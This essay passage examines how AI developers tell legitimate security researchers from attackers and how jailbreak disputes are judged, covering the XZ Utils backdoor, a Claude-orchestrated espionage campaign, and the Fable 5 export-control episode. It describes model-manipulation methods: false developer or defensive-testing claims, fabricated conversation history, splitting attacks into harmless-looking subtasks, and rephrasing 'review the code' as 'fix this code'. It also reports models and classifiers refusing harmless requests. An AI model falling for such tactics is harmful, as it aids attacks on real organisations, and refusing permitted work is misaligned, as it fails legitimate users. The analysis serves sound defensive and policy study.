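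A user can also talk some models into running a worthless identity check. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told each of five models that they had helped build it. All five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked each model to write ten questions that only a real developer could answer, and to judge the replies. Claude refused because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT wrote questions but concluded that good answers show knowledge and cannot establish identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama all accepted the claim after reading technical answers assembled without inside information.

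The damage was limited. Qwen and Mistral replied that the new status gave the user no extra privileges, though asking a model about its rules is a weaker test than sending it a request it should refuse. Llama claimed to see hidden settings on the computer it was running on, some of which conflicted with the actual machine, but still refused to reveal passwords or other secrets. Abbas and Xu report only one outcome per model, so their experiment shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

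An impostor may not need a cover story. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) sent eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, 50 real questions from a security forum that had both offensive and defensive uses or left the asker's authorisation unclear. The models answered fully 75.3% of the time. The rate fell to 57.8% when the team inserted fabricated replies in which the model appeared to have refused the same question earlier, and rose to 81.0% when the fabricated replies showed it accepting. The question and the asker stayed the same, so the apparent conversation history alone moved the rate by 23 percentage points.

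### The campaign that posed as defensive testing

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work.

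The operators falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. This claim took no effort to make, and they put their real effort into software that split each attack into small jobs for separate agents. Each job looked like routine technical work to the agent doing it. The group relied mostly on open-source testing tools that professionals also use, so its choice of tools would not have shown that it was malicious.

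The volume and persistence of the activity eventually exposed the group. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several every second. A testing firm might have had one of the 30 targets as a client, but it was unlikely to have had all of them. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts as it found them. A handful of the intrusions had succeeded by then.

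Developers could avoid false identities by ignoring identity and judging only the request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes rating each request on five properties:

- how much the answer would contribute to an attack
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much technical skill the task needs
- how much the answer would help defenders
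- how often legitimate users ask for such things.

A false job title doesn't help an impostor under this system. But the espionage group's small tasks would probably have scored well, because each looked harmless on its own.

Models may refuse more harmful tasks when they see all the steps in one conversation. In another test, Yang and colleagues led models through a task step by step within one conversation, and the share of full answers fell from 74.2% to 57.2%. In many of the new refusals, the models cited earlier parts of the dialogue. The espionage group's agents could not do this because each saw only its own job. However, honest users also got fewer full answers to plainly harmless questions, with the number falling from 199 out of 200 to 180.

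### Stolen accounts and real credentials

Some attackers use a real person's identity instead of inventing one. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that sent victims to imitation identity-check pages. The pages relayed everything to the real service, so the victim passed a real check while the group captured the documents and the logged-in session. The group also used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, get them through automated identity checks and store them for later. Once such a system exists, adding another identity takes little extra effort, and the person named on the account is the first to face any penalty.

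These checks protected financial and shopping services, but a stolen AI account is just as useful. An attacker with a customer's access key doesn't have to pass any check, because the customer has already done so, and the developer's records attribute the activity to the customer. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one company's stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 organisations in a month-long campaign run entirely on stolen keys, switching between keys to blend in with their owners' traffic.

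Attackers have also targeted models that the public can't use. The Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, none of which worked. Anthropic reports that other groups have targeted AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes, but gives no example of someone joining a programme under false pretences and then misusing it. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, but the report can include only misuse that Anthropic detected, and a skilled impostor is especially likely to escape detection.

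Two members of the Chinese-speaking espionage group could have passed as researchers using genuine credentials, such as an employer's reference or a certificate. Both were undergraduates in computing. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another.

An attacker can also have a genuine bug bounty record. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne from two companies that the affiliate had broken into and extorted. Anthropic doesn't confirm the payments. If they happened, the attacker had two paid reports to show any developer that asked for a track record.

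### North Korea's invented researchers

In January 2021, Google revealed that attackers had been posing as vulnerability researchers. Weidemann (2021), in *New campaign targeting security researchers*, attributed the fake identities to a government-backed group in North Korea. The group wanted to infect the computers of real researchers, who may know about unfixed flaws.

The group faked a professional reputation. It ran a research blog with analyses of publicly known flaws, and several Twitter accounts that praised and reposted one another. Some real researchers wrote guest posts without knowing whom they were helping, which made the blog more credible. After contacting a researcher, the group would suggest working together on a flaw and send a project file containing malware. Some researchers' computers were infected after they just visited the blog, even though their software was up to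 date.

The blog required time and some skill, but the group also took shortcuts. It posted a video of a supposed exploit for a recently patched Windows flaw, and viewers noticed that the exploit was fake. The group replied from another of its accounts that this was "not a fake video." A working exploit would have been much harder to produce than a faked video, but the viewers knew what to look for.

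The group, or one very like it, put more effort into its next campaign. Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) describes a conversation with one target that lasted for months before the attackers sent a malicious file, which exploited at least one software flaw that the maker did not yet know about. The attackers had also published an apparently useful tool for researchers on GitHub in September 2022 and kept updating it for about a year. The tool worked as described, but it could also download and run any code the attackers chose.

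The attackers lost the previously unknown flaw once Google reported it and the maker patched it. Google linked the campaign to the earlier one because their methods were similar. Anyone who judged these people by their conversation or software would have had good reasons to trust them.

### Two years of honest work on XZ Utils

The XZ Utils case is the best evidence of how much a long record of good work guarantees, although the attacker didn't claim to be a security researcher. XZ is free compression software that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby.

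*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the first contribution from someone calling themselves Jia Tan to October 2021. It was harmless, and so were the ones that followed. From April 2022, two other people began complaining on the mailing list that Collin, the maintainer, was too slow and should hand the project to someone new. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. The complainers' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, and the attacker probably invented both people.

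By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023, they published their first official version and redirected reports from Google's automated bug-finding service to themselves. In February 2024, nearly 28 months after their first contribution, they added a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on certain Linux servers without logging in.

The reviews and the track record did not expose Jia Tan. Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that remote logins on his test systems were using too much processing power. With the new version of XZ installed, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. In his public warning on 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) wrote that he was "*not* a security researcher". He thought Jia Tan was more likely to be responsible than to have had their account hacked, because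 Jia Tan had spent weeks discussing supposed fixes for the errors that the backdoor caused.

The attacker had faked two signals: a record of contributions, which took more than two years of real work, and public support, which took only a few emails. Only a few distributions, mostly test versions, had adopted the infected releases when Freund reported the backdoor. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, published soon afterwards, he had apparently caught it before anyone could use it.

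Jia Tan's record showed that they could maintain the software, but it was poor evidence of what they would do once they controlled it, because every good contribution also served the attack. Checking a passport might not have helped, because anyone able to put in two years of work could probably also have found a real person with genuine papers.

### Getting someone else to vouch

Abbas and Xu conclude that proof of identity has to come from outside the conversation, and the other cases suggest that it should also come from outside the applicant's circle. Jia Tan's supporters were probably fake, and the real researchers who wrote for the North Korean blog did not mean to vouch for anyone. A referee is worth consulting only if they exist independently of the applicant, know the applicant's work, and would lose something by being wrong. A university that shares the blame for misuse meets those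 conditions far better than a stranger on a mailing list.

A model can't be trusted to check references. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tried seven persuasion techniques on GPT-4o-mini, asking it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. It complied with 72.0% of the persuasion prompts and 33.3% of the control prompts. Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025) shows that the "authority" technique was in effect a false reference, in which the user claimed that a famous AI developer had promised the model would help. A reviewer can avoid this problem by telephoning the supposed referee. GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly weak model, so the effect may differ in size on newer ones.

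This safeguard is hardest on honest people without an institutional affiliation, such as the artist Reid Southen. It also gives referees power over the people who depend on them. A doctoral student might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses her university's commercial partner if the university can withdraw her access.

### Watching what members do

Monitoring users after admission exposed the espionage group that posed as defensive testers, and it can also catch people whose credentials are real. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Monitoring therefore finds a fair number of attackers, but this figure doesn't measure how many it misses.

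Monitoring also flags honest users. In the illustrative programme, after impostors have improved, 120 of the 9,430 members are attackers. If monitoring identifies 80% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine members, it flags 96 attackers and 93 researchers. Suspending every flagged account without review would make the programme much safer, leaving 24 attackers, but almost half of the suspended accounts would belong to honest people.

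In a September letter, Anthropic (2026) warned an approved member that its filters might still block permitted work by mistake. If that happened, the member was to check that the request came from the right organisation's account and then send details through a special form. This is a reasonable way to improve the filters, but it is slow for someone responding to a break-in.

Monitoring also requires data. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form, excluded organisations that had arranged for Anthropic not to store their data. Anthropic has since made exceptions for some of them.

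Stolen keys are a harder problem because the unusual activity appears under a trustworthy name. The developer has to compare the activity with what that customer normally does and where they normally connect from. By that test, a consultant who takes on a new kind of client and works from a hotel would look much like someone using a stolen key.

### Giving trusted people less to steal

Limiting what each member can do reduces an impostor's benefit from acceptance, so it can restore the second inequality without a better test of identity. If two years of work had earned Jia Tan only the right to propose changes, the attack would not have been worth the effort.

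Jia Tan could approve code, build the official releases and receive bug reports. Freund found that one part of the XZ backdoor was only in the release packages Jia Tan had built, not in the public source code. If someone else had built those packages from the public code, the attacker would have had to put that part where others could read it. Arch Linux switched to building XZ from the public code on the day Freund privately reported his discovery, even though its remote-login software did not load XZ and so was not exposed to the backdoor.

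This protection needs a second competent person, and Collin had accepted Jia Tan's help because he had no one else. Small projects and lone researchers often can't divide responsibilities as easily as large companies can.

A developer can limit an AI agent's targets as well as its tasks. Jones and colleagues propose that an agent should check what system it is about to attack, for instance by inspecting the site's security certificate, before it relies on the user's description. They also propose that agents should always refuse to attack systems in government, healthcare, power and transport. In the main test of current models, only 18 of 800 runs ended with the model refusing after it had examined the target and recognised that it should not attack it.

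A ban on those four sectors would be hard to evade with a false job title, but it would also stop a hospital from using an agent to test its own patient records system. Hospitals are frequent targets with small security budgets, so the ban would hurt them more than most. They would need an exception, and the developer would then have to decide who really works for a hospital.

### Taking access away

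Revocation raises the penalty in the second inequality, but mostly for people with a reputation to lose. A criminal with a store of verified accounts switches to another.

Revocation also cannot undo harm. Debian, another Linux distribution, withdrew the infected version of XZ on the day of Freund's private warning, but it then had to halt its work and rebuild the machines that produce its software, in case the backdoor had spread. An exploit that a model has already written is even harder to withdraw.

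Cancelling a stolen key stops the thief but also cuts off the company it was stolen from, which may need the model to investigate the theft. A developer could reduce this disruption by cancelling the key at once but leaving the company's approval in place, then telephoning a contact it recorded at enrolment and issuing a new key. A thief who has only the key could not answer that call, though an honest customer might lose an afternoon's work.

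## When companies and governments dispute what counts as an attack

People who decide whether someone is a researcher or an attacker often have a stake in the answer. A developer accused of copying newspaper articles has a reason to describe the accuser's tests as hacking, and a company that paid the people who took its customers' data would rather call them researchers than thieves. A government may already be in a dispute with the company whose model it declares unsafe.

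### OpenAI's claim that The New York Times hacked ChatGPT

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. It attached 100 examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced passages of its articles almost word for word. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and wrote that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". According to OpenAI, the hired person needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug, and used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use.

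The Times's lawyers called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false". They said they had only given the model the first few words or sentences of the newspaper's articles, and that looking for evidence of copying in a product anyone can use is not hacking.

OpenAI did not allege that anyone had broken into an account or a server, so "hack" here meant little more than unwelcome prompts. OpenAI's point about the number of attempts was stronger. If a passage appears once in thousands of tries, ordinary readers are unlikely to use ChatGPT instead of subscribing. But that argument is about how often copying happens, and it is just as strong without the accusation of hacking. The Times also had reasons to choose the most striking examples it could find, since it was seeking a great deal of money.

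Judge Sidney Stein let the main infringement claims go ahead in April 2025 without deciding whether the testing was hacking. The accusation then came up when the Times and other news organisations asked for 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, partly to rebut the claim that they had manufactured their examples. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand them over in November 2025, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. If ordinary users' conversations also contain copied articles, the accusation will look much weaker.

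### Uber's payment to data thieves

Uber deliberately made the opposite mistake. In autumn 2016, two men used stolen login details to get into the company's private code, where they found a key to its cloud storage, and downloaded data on about 57 million riders and drivers. They emailed the chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, and demanded a six-figure payment.

Uber paid the men $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which normally paid no more than $10,000. In return, they signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had not taken or stored any data.

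The label helped Uber because the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to it under oath about ten days before the email arrived. Uber would have had to make an embarrassing disclosure about a theft of this size, but companies routinely pay bounties without announcing them. Uber told neither the commission nor the people whose data was stolen until a year later, when new management disclosed the theft and fired Sullivan.

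The two men pleaded guilty to an extortion conspiracy in 2019. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony, and a judge later sentenced him to three years' probation. On appeal he argued that the confidentiality agreements had retroactively authorised the men's access, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument and upheld both convictions in March 2025. A company can invite people to test its systems, but it can't retroactively authorise a break-in by signing a contract with the intruders.

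In Sullivan's favour, the arrangement did help Uber identify the men and get their promise to delete the data. But by the usual tests of conduct, there was little doubt that they were malicious. They took millions of records when one would have proved the flaw, and they demanded money for their silence. Uber had the evidence to classify them correctly, but it also had a strong reason not to. Outsiders could not have noticed the misclassification, because a private bounty under a confidentiality agreement looks the same whether or not the recipient is honest.

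### How a jailbreak took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

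Researchers at Amazon soon got the model to give security help it was supposed to withhold. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him.

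Amazon's involvement may have been less accidental than that, since Fortune (2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reports that at least five other companies, which it doesn't name, called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an Anthropic source said. They cited a threat to national security but gave no details. Soon after 5 p.m., the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls on both models. Anthropic needed the government's approval before any foreign national could use them. US rules treat giving a foreign national access as an export, even inside the country, so the order covered some Anthropic employees.

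Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), who had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute or so, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick about what the letter would mean in practice, Lutnick told him that the goal was to take the models offline.

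The legal basis was doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick had relied on powers never designed for a model that people use over the internet. Anthropic objected publicly but obeyed.

### "Review the code" and "fix this code"

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

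By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and another Claude model, Opus, to "review the code for security issues". Fable 5 refused, but it complied when the researchers then asked the models to "fix this code". The researchers took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

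Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass. She believes Anthropic couldn't block the request without making the model worse at defence, because defenders find flaws, fix them and check the fixes every day. But a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and Kahn points out in *‘Fix this code’* (2026) that an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. A test that shows whether a patch works may also come close to being an exploit. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that someone could turn the scripts into proof-of-concept code (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

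"Fix this code" is a very common dual-use request. Whether it was also a jailbreak depends on what Anthropic meant to block. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models could find them without any bypass.

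Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) gave a fuller account. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. The company concluded that the technique had bypassed only the safety margin, in which Fable 5 blocks harmless requests as a precaution.

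Anthropic's description is mostly persuasive, with two reservations. The company lists writing exploits among the high-risk tasks that Fable 5 should refuse, so by its own categories that one output was more than routine bug fixing. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which were known or planted. It shows that those answers gave attackers nothing new, but not whether "fix this code" could have led Fable 5 to flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, which was presumably the government's real fear. A better test would have used difficult, unpublished flaws. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but gave no results.

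### What each party had at stake

Administration officials argued that Fable 5 was a special case because no other model had reached the level of Mythos. This principle is reasonable, since the same hole in a safeguard matters more when the model is more capable. They also complained about Anthropic's attitude. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) cites a source familiar with the officials' thinking, who said Anthropic had at first refused to treat the report as a real problem. A source close to the company denied this. The article also suggests that the dispute might end with an "attitude fix", after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", but engineers cannot test a safeguard against that standard.

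Anthropic and the US government had been quarrelling for months. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military and surveillance uses of its models. Officials were also angry that Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond a list they had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered the order without being the main reason for it. Senator Mark Warner publicly asked whether the order reflected security concerns "or something else", CyberScoop reported.

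| Party | Its account of the finding | Its other interests |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Told Anthropic and officials about a jailbreak, then refused to discuss its talks with the government | Had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but also sells its own AI models and has government customers |
| The administration | A bypass that unlocked dangerous hacking abilities | Was already in dispute with Anthropic over military contracts and foreign access to Mythos |
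| Anthropic | A narrow, minor finding that weaker models could match | Was losing sales of its best models while preparing to offer shares to the public |
| Moussouris | Normal defensive work | Runs a firm that advises on handling vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had picked her as a reviewer |

Amazon has $13 billion invested in Anthropic and, according to GeekWire, plans to invest up to $20 billion more. It would not casually damage the company, which makes its warning more credible. But Amazon may not have expected the government to react so strongly. Its report is good evidence that its researchers took what they found seriously, and much weaker evidence that the model should have been taken down.

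Moussouris told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her. Although she sits on one of the Commerce Department's advisory committees, the administration reportedly saw her as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether Haiku can write the same exploit.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that several other models were already good at finding bugs and writing exploits. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report when they signed. The letter is useful evidence about what other models can do and how much defenders depend on them, but it can't confirm her reading of the experiment.

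### How access returned

Senior Anthropic engineers reached Washington within two days of the order. The company wanted to show it had already dealt with the problem, a US official told Axios, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found its first changes inadequate. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

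The main technical change was a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that this is the damage she predicted, and that other American developers now feel pressure to make their filters just as sensitive. If Anthropic was right that the finding was harmless, it secured the model's return by rejecting more requests from honest users.

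Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". This is in some tension with the official's account that CAISI demanded more, though the researchers could have considered the safeguards strong overall and still wanted this gap closed.

Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards.
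- It will notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will share its reports on misuse before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". The result also affected other companies. OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 in early July while it held daily technical discussions with the government. One person familiar with the dispute described the new situation to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

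### Measuring how bad a jailbreak is

Companies can rate the severity of a flaw in ordinary software with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. No similar shared standard existed for jailbreaks in June, so Anthropic could call the finding minor while the government called it a national security threat.

The most important distinction in public was between universal and narrow jailbreaks, but it was a poor predictor of the government's response. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing in April, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Yet the US government first used export controls to restrict an AI model over a narrow jailbreak, in its order against Fable 5. Officials' belief that Mythos was in a class of its own could explain the difference.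 If so, the severity of a jailbreak depends at least as much on what it unlocks as on how many topics it works for.

Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks in July, after discussions with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale's first question is how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond what existing tools provide. If the answer is none, reviewers stop and rate the jailbreak 0, or "informational". Otherwise they add its scores on the other questions, such as how easy it is to use, to get a provisional level. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

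Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw just before then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

The Amazon finding has zero capability gain by Anthropic's account, so the scoring ends there. If the government was right that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities, the finding would score highly on most of the scale, because using the prompt "fix this code" takes no skill and newspapers had printed it within days. In June, the scale would have narrowed the argument to a question that people can test by giving the same tasks to other models, though it wouldn't have settled the argument.

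Reviewers may raise a provisional score but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak produces a single exceptionally dangerous result. This stops a developer from persuading reviewers to lower a high score, but the developer still sets the initial score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, welcome the scale but warn that developers have an incentive to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack.

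CNAS had proposed a similar test a few days earlier, but theirs also measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a long conversation, or an agent that carries out many steps on its own. This matters because a bypass that lasts through a day of autonomous work is far more useful to a criminal than one that produces a paragraph. CNAS would also match the response to the severity, from patching the jailbreak, to restricting the model to users with verified identities, to removing the model from public use.

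Neither proposal sets the score at which a government should take a model offline. Setting that threshold is arguably a political decision, but the lack of one was much of the problem in June. Anthropic's scale also covers only hacking, so jailbreaks that help with biological weapons have no equivalent rating.

### What researchers may learn from the case

A researcher who reports a jailbreak now has to consider that the government might withdraw the model from everyone, including the defenders she wants to help. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, and Pliny the Liberator cited fear of "model bans" as a reason for withholding a jailbreak. If other researchers reason the same way, developers will hear about fewer flaws.

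A researcher can't count on keeping a jailbreak from officials by telling only Anthropic, since the company has promised to pass significant ones on to them. The promise makes sense for a jailbreak that helps people attack power grids. But Anthropic decides what is significant, and the researcher can't easily predict what officials will do with the information.

A government is sometimes the right place to report a vulnerability. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced clear instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A researcher in that position has good reason to contact the authorities next, but the confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for such jailbreaks could prevent it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want those agreements to allow reports to governments and to other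 affected developers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are much happier with the HackerOne programme that Anthropic opened for Fable 5 after the shutdown. Anyone can submit a hacking jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other developers about it, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Anthropic still keeps its programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks closed, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the size of the risk. Researchers might conclude that they will get better terms through a public crisis than by asking politely.

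Every current model has some jailbreak, so a company with connections in government can always find one in a rival's product and could use it to get the product removed. Nothing suggests that Amazon acted to hurt a rival. But if a narrow finding and a phone call can get a model removed within two days, a company may eventually try this against a competitor.

### Proposals for a neutral body

Most proposals for a central body would do more to improve how reports are delivered than how they are judged. In 2025, Longpre and Appel, with 32 co-authors, proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive standard reports and send them to every affected party, including companies that build products on someone else's model. For flaws in a model's output, they recommend reporting how often the bad output appears. In OpenAI's dispute with The New York Times, that figure would have been more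 useful than the accusation of a "hack".

FLARE-AI carries out part of the plan. A researcher fills in one form, with as few as six required answers, and can send it to several developers, incident databases and coordinators such as CERT/CC at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design. Longpre and colleagues chose not to store reports centrally, because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract thieves. This is sensible, but it means FLARE-AI cannot later confirm who reported what and when. A researcher who wants an independent record has to send a copy to a coordinator.

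In June, Anthropic and the government had no one they both trusted to say how serious the finding was. Better routing of the finding would have made little difference. Amazon had no trouble reaching Anthropic or the White House, and Amazon and Anthropic already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with its own system for sharing information about threats.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal comes closest to providing that. Their clearinghouse would grade jailbreaks against a common standard, with help from outside specialists, and then tell all affected developers and the relevant government agencies at the same time. Everyone would keep the details secret for a limited period while developers worked on fixes. Afterwards the clearinghouse would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund that developers contribute to, and release statistics on how quickly each company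 fixes its models.

The plan has some weaknesses. The clearinghouse would keep a collection of working jailbreaks, which FLARE-AI avoids doing, and it would depend on money from the companies it grades. It would check the identity of everyone who submits a report, which would put off pseudonymous researchers. Fixed contributions over several years would make it harder for a developer to withdraw funding after a bad grade, and the clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports without paying for them.

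CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and assess the risk before the government responds. Both agencies have the expertise and can see classified information about attackers, which no university could match. But they are part of the government whose decision is in question, and the NSA had reportedly wanted export controls before anyone reported the jailbreak. Their findings would be more credible if an outside body could repeat the tests. In July, the White House launched a clearinghouse for software flaws, which Moussouris, in *Insights*, describes as a way to coordinate scanning, confirm findings and prioritize repairs. Judging jailbreaks is a different job, and the government would still be in charge if the clearinghouse took it on.

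CERT/CC is more independent of developers and has handled jailbreaks before, but it mostly records disagreements without resolving them, as it did with DeepSeek's objection in 2025.

A neutral judge could have run useful tests on Fable 5 in a few days, given Amazon's report, access to Fable 5 and several weaker models, and a set of difficult, unpublished flaws. If "fix this code" got Fable 5 to find flaws that the other models missed, the government would have had a strong case for restricting it. If not, Anthropic's description would have been right. In an emergency, the government might have to impose a restriction before the tests were finished, but it could let the restriction lapse unless the results supported it.

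A judge like this could not force a government to accept its findings, and it would not have helped with Uber, which told nobody outside the company about its problem. It would also have to be in place before a dispute begins. By the time Anthropic asked Moussouris for her opinion, the administration was ready to dismiss almost any expert the company chose, and Anthropic would have had similar doubts about a reviewer from the NSA.
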